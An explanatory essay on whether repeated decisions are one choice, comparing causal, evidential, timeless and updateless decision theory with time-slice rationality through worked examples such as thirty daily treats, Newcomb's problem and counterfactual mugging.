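# Timeless decision theory and whether decisions on different days are one choice

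## The problem of the repeated choice

Much of decision theory, the study of how people should choose given what they believe and want, concerns single decisions. But many decisions recur, such as whether to smoke, whether to save money this month, or whether to take the same bet on the same terms as yesterday. Someone facing such a decision can decide for each day separately or choose as though deciding for all those days at once. Timeless decision theory, devised by the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, supports the second approach because a person who follows it chooses as though setting the output of the computation behind the choice on every day that the computation runs. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory also supports it, because a person who follows that theory picks a whole policy before observing anything and then keeps to it. Critics answer that people control only what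 they do now, or that ordinary plans and a little self-prediction produce the same conduct without a new theory.

The difference matters because a series of decisions can serve a person badly even when each one looks sensible. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), calls this a dynamic choice problem. In one of her examples, a person wants a decent retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes near, prefers one more trivial indulgence before starting. This person keeps planning to save and may never save anything.

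### Thirty treats

In an invented example with small numbers, a person can eat a treat on each of 30 days. Eating it gives 6 units of pleasure that day and takes away 10 units the next day. The person gives full weight to today and half weight to every later day, however distant.

Today's treat is then worth 6 − 5 = +1. A treat on any later day, seen from today, is worth half of (6 − 10), which is −2. From day 1 the main courses look like this:

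| Course over the 30 days | Worth, seen from day 1 |
|---|---|
| Eat every day | 1 − 58 = −57 |
| Never eat | 0 |
| Eat on day 1 only | +1 |

Suppose the person takes each day by itself. On day 1 they decide only whether to eat that day's treat. Days 2 to 30 add the same amount to the total either way, so eating is better, at +1 against 0. This holds even for someone who fully expects to eat on all the later days, since eating the first treat gives −57 and skipping it gives −58. On day 2 the 10 units of harm from the first treat arrive regardless, so the comparison is again +1 against 0. The same is true on every later day, so the person eats all 30 treats, for 180 units of pleasure and 300 of harm.

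An *act*, in this example, is eating or not eating on one day. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the chooser might be in, such as "never eat" or "eat on day 1 and at no other time". There are 2³⁰ policies that depend only on the date, a little over a billion. The daily eater never compares any of them. Someone who compared them on day 1 would find it best to eat that day and never again, and someone who compared them afresh on day 2 would find it best to eat on day 2 and never again. Much of the dispute is about whether "eat today and never again" is a policy available to a person who will reason the same way tomorrow.

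### Why the preference turns round

The half weight in the example is a simple form of *present bias*, extra weight on what happens now, which makes preferences reverse as a temptation comes near. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a chore. Ask people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15, and virtually everyone, they suppose, picks the seven hours. Ask again on the morning of April 1 and most are apt to put it off. Their model, which they took over from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, has two parameters. If u(t) is how well things go for the person at time t, the value of a course of action at that time is

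u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

Here δ represents ordinary impatience, which reduces value by the same fraction for each step of delay, and β is an extra discount on all future rewards. In the treat example, β = ½ and δ = 1.

Ordinary impatience alone does not cause preference reversals. Bermúdez gives the standard example in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*. Someone with a constant discount rate who prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow will also prefer $10 in 100 days to $11 in 101 days. Most people do not discount at a constant rate. Someone who prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow may well choose to wait the extra day when the options are $10 in 100 days and $11 in 101 days.

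*Dynamic consistency* means still wanting, when the time comes, to do what you earlier wanted yourself to do. The treat-eater lacks it. On the evening before day 1, all 30 treats are in the future and each is worth −2, so the person wants to eat none of them. The next morning, the first treat is worth +1, so the person wants to eat it.

A series of choices can go wrong without any such reversal. Andreou recounts Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that passes a tiny current through his body. Once a week, he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it back. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he prefers each step to stopping, yet he would far rather be at setting 0 than in agony at setting 1,000. His preferences stay the same throughout, but like the treat-eater, he ends up in a situation he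 does not want because he judges every step separately.

### Two days as a prisoner's dilemma

Economists who study present bias usually model the person at each moment as a separate agent, who controls present behaviour and leaves later behaviour to future selves. The first two days of the example, taken alone, can then be written as a game. In each cell below, the first number is the result's value as seen from day 1, and the second is its value as seen from day 2.

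| | Abstain on day 2 | Eat on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain on day 1** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **Eat on day 1** | +1, −10 | −1, −9 |

The figure is −10 because by day 2 the pleasure of the first treat is past and its harm counts in full. (Counting the past pleasure, at half or even full weight, would make the figure less negative but wouldn't change the order of the four results.) On each day, eating is better by 1, whatever the person does on the other day. Yet judged from either day, eating twice is worse than not eating at all. These are the payoffs of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two separated people each gain by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

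Two prisoners who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other, but the person on day 2 can do nothing to the person on day 1, who has already eaten or abstained. Restraint on day 2 can therefore be a reason for restraint on day 1 only through what the person on day 1 expects.

Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, discusses a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike and know it. If one twin cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate, because the two have no contact. Weirich concludes that each should act uncooperatively. One person on two similar days is much like such a pair, and whether Weirich's conclusion applies to that person's choices depends on a wider disagreement about evidence and causes.

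### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised the usual test case for that disagreement, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or take both. A being with an excellent record of prediction has already predicted the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. The person is almost certain that the prediction is right.

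| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Its followers weigh each result by the probability of the state of the world *given* the act:

evidential value of A = Σ P(S given A) × value of (A and S)

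With a 99 percent reliable predictor, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box.

*Causal decision theory* is the rule of choosing the act whose effects one expects to be best. In the version by the philosopher David Lewis, the chooser lists hypotheses K about how the things that matter depend causally on the act, and gives each hypothesis a probability that stays the same from act to act:

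causal value of A = Σ P(K) × value of (A and K)

The predictor has already made its prediction, so the chance that the box contains $1,000,000 is some fixed p. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

People who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept this but reply, as Weirich reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the puzzle rewards irrationality. They can also agree that a rational person would prepare for the puzzle by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box is a mistake when the time comes to choose. On that view, the best policy to have may call for an act that is not the best one to perform, and the rational act is the one that is best in the circumstances at the time.

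The link between the boxes and the two days is closer than analogy. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, has each of two prisoners decide whether to take a thousand dollars, with a million going to each one whose partner declines. From either prisoner's side this is Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis also points out that the "prediction" need not come first. It may happen before, during or after the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Days that follow one another can therefore stand in the same relation as prisoners in separate cells, provided that eating on one day does nothing to cause eating on the next. (A treat that created a craving would be a different and less puzzling case, since a causal decision theorist would count the craving among its effects.)

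The two choosers also don't have to be very alike for the two rules to disagree. Lewis calculates that with a thousand against a million, the rules disagree as soon as the chooser's average confidence in a match exceeds 0.5005. For the treats, let d be the amount by which eating today, compared with abstaining, raises the person's estimate of the chance of eating on each later day. On day 1 the evidential advantage of eating is 1 − 58d, which is negative when d exceeds 1/58, or about 0.017. When only one later day remains, the advantage is 1 − 2d, so d must exceed 1/2 for abstaining to come out ahead. On day 30 no later days remain, so an evidential decision theorist who remembers the previous 29 days eats the last treat. The causal advantage of eating is +1 on every day, however alike the days are. Lewis favors the causal rule in both the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

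### Three ways through a sequence

Writers on sequences of decisions distinguish three ways of handling them. A *myopic* chooser takes whatever looks best by their present preferences, without predicting their later choices or consulting their earlier ones. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts their later choices and makes the best present choice given them, binding themselves if necessary. A *resolute* chooser carries out an earlier plan even though their present preferences, taken alone, favour something else.

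Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, use the story of Ulysses and the sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay on their island for good. Ulysses would most like to sail past unbound and get home. A naïve Ulysses tries this, hears the song and never leaves the island. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has the crew tie him to the mast. Steele and Stefánsson do not add a resolute Ulysses who sails past unbound. On their account, resolute choice differs from sophisticated choice only under certain conditions, which Ulysses does not meet because the song changes his attitudes. Bermúdez uses the term more broadly, for anyone who keeps to an earlier plan even though their preferences have temporarily reversed, and in that sense the treat-eater could be resolute. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that, given what a preference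 is, it makes sense to choose against one's preferences for the sake of a plan. They argue that if a person cares about honouring earlier commitments, that concern is already among the person's preferences.

In the treat example, the myopic chooser eats 30 times. A sophisticated chooser who cannot bind their later choices also eats 30 times, because knowing that they will eat tomorrow doesn't change the +1 from eating today. If offered a lock on day 1 that would keep the later treats out of reach, they would give up as much as 58 units for it, but would still eat the first treat. A resolute chooser who had decided the evening before to eat no treats would eat none.

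Foresight can do harm when a person has no way to commit to a plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine someone with a coupon for one film on any of four Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order, and a person with present bias counts anything later at half its value. A person without present bias waits for the 13. A naïve person plans to wait, but on the third Saturday takes the 8, since half of 13 is only 6.5. A sophisticated person foresees that he would take the 8 on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore be worth only 4 to him, so he would take the 5. Knowing this, he values waiting at only 2.5 on the first Saturday, so he takes the 3. When the unpleasant part comes first, as with writing a report, foresight tends to help, because the person sees how much harm delay will do.

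### What divides the positions

One disagreement is over whether the days are 30 choices or one. If they are 30, the person on day 1 decides about one treat with the other 29 held fixed, and eating is better. If they are one, because the same reasoning will give the same answer each day, the comparison is between −57 and 0, and "today only" is no longer an option. Evaluating policies instead of acts is not enough to rule that option out. In Bermúdez's account, Johanna Thoma presses this point against philosophers who defend self-control by judging strategies of deliberation. A strategy that makes an exception for the present temptation will usually look better to the tempted person than one that makes none, so the troublesome preference returns as a preference between strategies.

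The other disagreement is over whose standpoint decides which result is better. Seen from day 1, eating every day is 57 units worse than never eating. Seen from day 30, when only the last two treats still make a difference, it is 9 units worse, and it is worse from every day in between. Never eating therefore passes what economists call a Pareto test, which counts a change as an improvement if it is better from some standpoints and worse from none. The test can't settle whether to make a single exception on day 1, which is worth +1 seen from that day and −10 seen from the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the test is too strict because one day's standpoint can block a verdict that holds from nearly all the others. They prefer a long-run view, taken from an imaginary moment before the sequence starts, that weights all days equally. On that view the exception is worth 6 − 10 = −4, and the person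 should refuse it. But nobody ever chooses from that moment, and the person who has to give up the treat on day 1 may ask why it should have authority over the choice.

Edward McClennen defends resolute choice by applying the Pareto comparison across a person's successive *time-slices*. A time-slice is the person at one moment, with the beliefs and preferences of that moment. Thoma objects that the argument requires each time-slice to be close enough to the others to care about their preferences and resolutions, but separate enough that its own preferences do not simply override theirs. She sees no way for a time-slice to be both.

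## Updateless decision theory: one policy chosen in advance

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, a person judges choices from the standpoint they had before observing anything. Dai (2009) put the idea together in *Towards a New Decision Theory* from discussions on the forum LessWrong and some of his own thoughts, because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon.

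### The rule

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S. Its input X is all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a large program that runs S in one or more places. If S returns Y on input X, it does so everywhere the world runs it on X, and so does any other program that always gives the same outputs as S. S computes what would happen under each possible output, without first updating its probabilities on X, and returns the output with the highest expected utility.

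In its later form, the rule is to pick the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, P(w) is the probability of w before any observation (the *prior*), and U(w, π) is how well things go in w for someone who follows π. McAllister (2011) sets this out formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The sum does not depend on the input. The chooser uses the input only afterwards, to look up the act that the chosen policy assigns to it.

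In Dai's first version, an agent chose one act at a time, using the prior to judge which response to the present input was best. He replaced it in 2010 because someone following it could fail to coordinate with themselves. In an example from LessWrong's page on the theory, a person sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. They get nothing unless a simulation of them, shown the other side of the coin, picks the same amount. If they think the simulation will pick $10 with probability q, then picking $10 has an expected value of 10q dollars and picking $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − q) dollars, so they pick $10 whenever q is above 2/3. Someone who compares whole policies chooses the policy of picking $20 whichever side comes up.

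Followers of the theory don't ignore evidence, despite its name. Dai describes an urn with five red and five white balls, from which someone draws one ball after another. Before each draw, the chooser states a probability that the ball will be red and is scored for accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. Someone who updated on each draw in the ordinary way would give the same answers. The two methods give different answers only when what a person would do in one situation affects the outcome in another.

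### How it differs from timeless decision theory

Someone who follows timeless decision theory also chooses as though fixing the output of a computation wherever it runs. The difference lies in what they do with their observations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories along two axes. One is how the chooser connects a decision with its results: by evidence, by physical causes, or by "logical" causes, which include the effects of one's reasoning on every other run of the same reasoning. They call theories of the last kind *functional*. The other axis divides *updateful* theories from *updateless* ones. For a functional chooser, the two expected utilities are

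updateful: E[U | do(D), Obs]

updateless: E[U | do(D̃)]

D is the act, D̃ is the rule that maps observations to acts, and Obs is what the chooser has observed. *Do* means that the chooser sets the act or rule and traces the consequences forward.

MacDermott and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes to distinguish between the theories. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the person would leave the thousand behind if they saw the million there.

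| Chooser | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defects |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperates |

An updateful chooser who sees $1 million in the second box reasons that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. But the predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable, this chooser can expect $11,000, while someone who would take only the second box on seeing it full can expect $990,010.

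The taxonomy has no entry for timeless decision theory. The updateful functional chooser is the closest match, since a follower of Yudkowsky's theory picks an act given what they now know. The fourth row shows that the two axes are independent. An updateless causal chooser sticks to a plan after seeing the million, yet defects against a twin who reasons in exactly the same way. For repeated choices, this means that linking today's decision to tomorrow's is separate from refusing to update on today's news.

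### Counterfactual mugging

Five months before Dai's proposal, *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) described a case that depends on the second of these. Omega, a predictor known to be completely honest, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks a person for $100. On heads, it gives the person $10,000 only if it predicts they would have paid on tails. The person first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

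| Policy | Heads | Tails | Worth before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 over refusing. For someone who has already seen tails, paying only loses $100. Nesov rules out two easy answers by stipulating that Omega will never come back and that there is no parallel world where the coin landed heads and somebody collects the $10,000. He leaves open whether giving up the $100 counts as winning.

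An updateless chooser pays, while causal and evidential decision theorists keep the money, because paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good that is still uncertain. A timeless decision theorist who updates on the toss should also keep it, although LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* describes the theory's answer as undefined.

Updateless choice is stranger than resolute choice, because a resolute person carries out a plan they once made, while the person Omega approaches never made a plan about this game and must act on the one they would have made. One commenter under Nesov's post defends this by saying that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes. Another replies that the coin has already landed, so there is no longer a 50% chance of $10,000 to want. Philosophers who judge each choice by the chooser's present beliefs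 would agree with the second commenter.

Those who refuse to pay would often have agreed to if someone had asked them sooner. According to LessWrong, an evidential decision theorist would sign a binding agreement to pay at any time before learning how the coin fell. A causal decision theorist would sign only before Omega examined them to make its prediction, because after that the signature can't influence the prediction. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that when a decision rule brings disaster only to people who cannot bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds that this claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps the updateless recommendations but presents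 them as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory.

### The mugging every morning

Suppose Omega comes every morning for 30 days and tosses a fresh coin each time. If Omega correctly predicts that someone will pay whenever asked, that person can expect 30 × $4,950 = $148,500, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. The payer loses money over the month only if all 30 coins land tails, which has a chance of about one in a billion, because the $10,000 from a single head exceeds the other 29 payments by $7,100. Payers therefore almost always end the month richer than refusers, but whether a causal decision theorist should pay on a particular morning depends on what that payment causes.

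In one version, Omega uses a record of past payments instead of reading minds. On heads, it pays anyone who paid the last time it asked. Paying on day 29 costs $100 and gives a 50% chance of $10,000 the next morning, for an expected net gain of $4,900. Causal decision theorists and followers of the other theories, including updateless ones, all pay on every tails morning before day 30, when a payment earns nothing from any standpoint. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argues similarly for paying in a recurring game, because paying raises the chance of winning the next round. The same page notes that causal decision theory seems to recommend paying too.

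Such repetition may also explain why the single case seems less absurd to some people. A commenter under Nesov's post imagines that while you are out, your friend Bob buys you one of the last two $100 tickets in a $10,000 draw. The ticket loses and Bob asks for his $100. One reader says you owe it to him. Another points out that the $100 is an investment in your long friendship with Bob, and that you have no such friendship with Omega.

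In the other version, Omega scans the person once, before day 1, and bases all 30 predictions on the scan. Paying today now has no effect on later offers, so a causal decision theorist refuses every time. (If Omega made a fresh scan each night, the same person would gladly sign a contract each evening to pay the next morning, and without a contract would still refuse.)

An evidential decision theorist may pay, because paying today is evidence that they would also pay on later days, and therefore that Omega has predicted they would. Let d be how much paying today raises their estimated chance that they would pay on each later day. With k days left after today, paying is worth −$100 + $4,950 × k × d, which is positive when d exceeds about 0.02/k. This threshold is roughly 0.0007 on day 1, but on day 30 they refuse because no later days remain.

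But that last refusal can lead to refusal on every earlier day. A person who is already sure of refusing on day 30 learns nothing about day 30 by paying on day 29. So d is zero on day 29 and they refuse then too, and the same argument applies to each earlier day, back to day 1. A timeless decision theorist who updates on each toss pays for the sake of later mornings if a single computation that doesn't depend on the date settles every tails morning. But if the computation does depend on the date, each day can have its own output, and the same backward argument leads them to refuse every day.

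An updateless chooser's policy of paying does not unravel. A policy of paying on day 30 is worth $4,950 by itself under the beliefs held before the tosses, because it earns $10,000 if that day's coin lands heads. The same is true of every other day, whatever the person does on the rest.

| Chooser, having seen tails | Single offer | Daily, Omega keeps a record | Daily, Omega makes one early scan |
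|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Refuses | Pays until the last day | Refuses |
| Evidential | Refuses | Pays until the last day | Pays while today is enough of a sign of later days |
| Timeless, updating on the toss | Refuses | Pays until the last day | Pays while one computation settles later days |
| Updateless | Pays | Pays until the last day | Pays every time |

The updateless chooser who pays every morning treats the heads and tails of a single day as one choice, rather than all 30 mornings. They could consider each morning separately, from a standpoint just before that morning's toss, and would still pay every time.

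### A policy can name the date

The choice about the 30 treats, each tempting only on its own day, involves no coin flip or other uncertainty, so the best policy depends only on the preferences that go into U and not on the prior.

Dai's input X contains all of a person's memories and sensory data, so day 1 and day 2 are different inputs for someone who can check the date, and a policy may assign them different acts. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, describes a person who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and who can act as though it were both "until you learn which it is". Without such memory loss, people usually know which day it is.

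The best policy for a person choosing on the evening before day 1 is never to eat. If the person chooses on day 1 instead, the best policy is to eat that day and abstain afterwards (+1), and on each later morning they would again make an exception for that day.

So two people could both follow the updateless rule exactly, yet the one who used the evening's preferences would eat no treats and the one who used day 1's preferences would eat one. A third person who chose a whole policy afresh every morning, by that morning's preferences, would eat all 30 treats, exactly like someone who never thinks beyond the present day.

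Dai's theory excludes the third person because it uses a single, unchanging utility function, which ranks whole histories of the world without reference to "now". In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this among the theory's unsolved problems. Values that refer to the chooser's own position, such as a special concern for "me" or "now", change as that position changes. Updateless decision theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the chooser has no such values, but Dai writes that people seem to have them. Present bias is one such value. Before the treat-eater can apply the theory, somebody has to choose permanent weights, and the theory doesn't settle whether to use those of the evening before or those of day 1.

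Abstaining on day 1 is best only if the person can rule out the policy of eating on that day alone. To rule it out, they need a further reason to think that all the days must go the same way. Dai's first version allowed for such a reason, because someone choosing one act at a time might believe that eating today makes eating on later days more likely. They would then abstain if the link were strong enough. In the revised version, the person compares whole policies, and "eat on day 1 only" beats "never eat" by 1. This change fixed the coordination failure, but it also meant that the similarity between the days could no longer count against making an exception.

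McAllister's formal statement leaves one way to rule out the policy "today only". The chooser compares only those policies that, for all they know, they may be following, so a person who was certain of reasoning tomorrow exactly as they reason today could exclude it. But that conclusion depends on the person's certainty, which a timeless decision theorist could appeal to just as well.

### Trusting one's later selves

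A person whose later selves will stick to the policy doesn't need locks or contracts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove when this is so. They are concerned with the safety of AI systems that could rewrite themselves, since designers would want such a system not to want to remove its own safeguards. The mathematics, however, applies to any agent that makes choices. They divide an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if it would prefer not to modify the later one, given the chance. By this definition, the treat-eater does not trust their later selves, because on day 1 they would pay for a lock on the remaining treats.

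Their first theorem concerns the revised theory, in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Suppose a policy's success depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Then a policy that includes self-modification does exactly as well as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, and the agent at one moment never has to rely on itself at another.

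Demski and colleagues therefore return to Dai's first version, where the agent decides separately at each moment. Their second theorem gives the same result for this version, but only by assuming that the agent never has a coordination failure, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The third theorem is more realistic in that the agent knows it will follow the rule later, but not which acts it will choose. However, the theorem also requires that each self-modification change only one response to one observation, and that the agent estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

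All three theorems assume that the agent has the same prior and utility function at every moment. The treat-eater has a different utility function each morning, so the theorems don't show that the treat-eater could safely leave the treats unlocked on day 1. They do bear on the daily mugging, where a person's values stay the same and only their information changes. An updateless chooser doesn't need the contract that a causal decision theorist would sign each evening in that case.

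### Which prior?

People who want the same things can still disagree about whether to pay Omega if their priors differ. A commenter under Nesov's post invents No-mega, a being that never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior chance that the being who appears is No-mega. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Once Omega has appeared, ordinary updating would make No-mega irrelevant, but an updateless chooser still counts the cases in which No-mega would have come. The commenter who worked out such a threshold, for smaller stakes, had first asked why anyone would use an old prior instead of their current beliefs. Others reply that No-mega is very unlikely, and that an opposite being, which rewards payers, is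 about as likely and cancels it out.

Demski and colleagues show that the right use of evidence depends on how Omega makes its prediction. In their variant, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the person some practice tosses first. The stakes are $10 and $100. If Omega predicts what the person would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias from them and pay only if the chance of being asked is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the person might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of the tosses. In a daily mugging with such a coin, Omega's method of prediction would also determine whether yesterday's tosses should affect today's answer.

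A greater difficulty is that real reasoners have poor priors. A person or machine with limited computing power starts with unchecked beliefs about mathematics and logic. Demski and colleagues call this starting point "terrible" and say a policy based on it would be close to arbitrary. They want a version of the theory whose followers act as if they had updated unless they have a good reason not to, and they conjecture conditions that might produce one.

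Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for someone who has a given prior and wants to maximise expected value by it. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they could get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with agents who started from different ones. Dai himself is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track. One of his reasons is that it assumes a chooser who can read their own source code and work out which other decisions depend on the same reasoning, which people cannot do. This matters especially for someone who faces the same decision every day.

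## Each choice on its own: the case for time-slice rationality

An updateless chooser makes every choice from the standpoint they had before seeing any evidence. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), denies that one moment of a person's life has this authority over another. He argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, we should treat two time-slices of one person much like two different people.

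The thesis has two parts. *Synchronicity* is the claim that the attitudes someone ought to have at a given time do not depend directly on their attitudes at other times. *Impartiality* is the claim that people should treat their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes like their beliefs about other people's attitudes. A resolution someone made last night can still matter this morning, but only as a friend's advice might, for instance because the person knew something then that they have since forgotten.

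Common sense seems to count against time-slice rationality. Hedden imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics four times in a day without learning anything new, and a conference where different physicists hold the same range of views. Frank seems irrational and the conference seems normal, which suggests that people owe their past and future selves a consistency they don't owe to strangers. Hedden instead attributes the contrast to evidence, which differs among the physicists but stays the same for Frank. If a body of evidence supports exactly one state of belief, as Hedden thinks, Frank must be wrong for much of the day, and two physicists with exactly the same evidence would have to agree too.

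Many epistemologists reject that premise, and Hedden offers only preliminary arguments for it. But if he is right, we need no separate rule requiring consistency over time. Someone who wakes on 30 mornings with the same evidence and the same preferences should judge the choice the same way each time, even though no morning's decision binds any other.

### Personal identity and present evidence

Hedden's first argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter destroys a woman's body in New York and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. Yet to work out what the woman in Los Angeles ought to believe, we need to know only her evidence. If rationality required people to stay consistent with their own earlier beliefs, we would first have to settle whether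 she is the woman from New York. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not mention personal identity.

One could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with the original. Hedden replies that continuity comes in degrees, and doubts anyone could build those degrees into a precise rule. He also sees no reason why continuity with an earlier believer should affect what the evidence supports.

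Hedden's other argument is that what is rational for someone depends on their perspective, which consists of their present state of mind. He uses an example from Frank Arntzenius, in which a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. Travellers who go by the mountains keep their memories, but those who go by the sea have their memory of the journey replaced on arrival with a false memory of the mountains. Someone who takes the mountain road is rightly certain of it on the way. Once inside the city, they would remember mountains whichever way they had come, so Hedden thinks their confidence should fall to one half. The usual rule for updating beliefs would leave them certain, because they have learned nothing new about their route. Hedden thinks the rule is wrong, because an experience should not still support certainty once someone can no longer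 tell it from a false memory.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues against separating a person's beliefs in this way. He holds that when people's evidence gets worse over time, they should keep the beliefs that their better evidence supported, because otherwise their beliefs would become less accurate in a way they could foresee. The traveller could then presumably stay certain about the mountains. But Schwarz agrees with Hedden about how to treat one's future choices, so the case for deciding each day separately does not depend entirely on the argument from present evidence.

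### Nobody chose the sequence

Hedden applies his view to action in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013), a version of which appears in his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). He calls a series of acts a *tragic sequence* if, at every moment, the person would prefer some other series they could have performed. One of his examples is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist of 20 who will inherit $100,000 at 60 and knows that he will be a fervent rightist by then. At 20 he can sign a contract that will send $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to donate regardless of what he does at the other, but he would rather make neither donation than both, because they cancel each other out.

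Eating all 30 treats is also a tragic sequence, since on each of the 30 days the person prefers eating none to eating all 30. Many philosophers take such a result to show that the preferences behind it are somehow irrational. Hedden reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Each day, the person ought, given their preferences, to eat. They also ought not to eat on all 30 days. They can't do all of this, so whatever they do, they do something they ought not to do. No rational person could be in that position, so the preferences must be irrational.

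Hedden rejects the argument's assumption that "ought" applies to whole sequences as well as to what a person does at one moment. In his view, something is an option for a person only if they can do it and believe that it is fully under their control. What options they have must also depend only on their present beliefs and desires. A hiker who could wade across a swollen creek but seriously doubts it is not irrational to look for another crossing. Hedden argues that only decisions meet all these conditions. Eating nothing for 30 days is therefore not an option on day 1, because 29 of the abstentions are up to later selves. *Deciding* to eat nothing for 30 days may be an option, but its value depends on what the person expects to happen afterward.

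On this view, whether "eat today and never again" is available to the treat-eater depends on how much today's decision affects later days. Let r be the chance, after a given decision, that they eat on each later day. Deciding to eat today and abstain afterwards is worth 1 − 58r on day 1. If the decision has no effect on later days, r is 1 and the decision is worth −57, the same as deciding to eat every day. If it fully controls later days, r is 0 and it is worth +1. Deciding never to eat is worth −58r, so as long as r is the same for both decisions, deciding to eat today is better by 1. Greater self-control would help the treat-eater a lot, but it would not by itself give them a reason to skip the first treat.

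Hedden fills in the nobleman's story in three ways. In the first, the young man correctly believes that he will stick to whatever he decides, but he signs the contract and leaves the later donation to be settled at 60. That decision is irrational, because he could have decided to give to the left and never to the right. In the second, he makes exactly that decision, wrongly expecting it to last, and at 60 he reconsiders and gives to the right. In the third, he believes from the start that he can't control what he will do at 60, so he gives what he can now. In the last two versions both donations take place, but neither decision is irrational, and he doesn't choose the pair of donations at either age.

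Hedden compares this with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When two prisoners both defect and end up worse off, people don't usually conclude that the pair acted irrationally as a group. One objection is that people care about their future selves, while the prisoners don't care about each other. Hedden replies that this concern should already be part of a person's present preferences. In the treat example, the person on day 1 already counts tomorrow's harm at half weight and still prefers to eat. Anyone who thinks half is too little is objecting to the preference itself and needs an argument against it that doesn't rely on how the month turns out.

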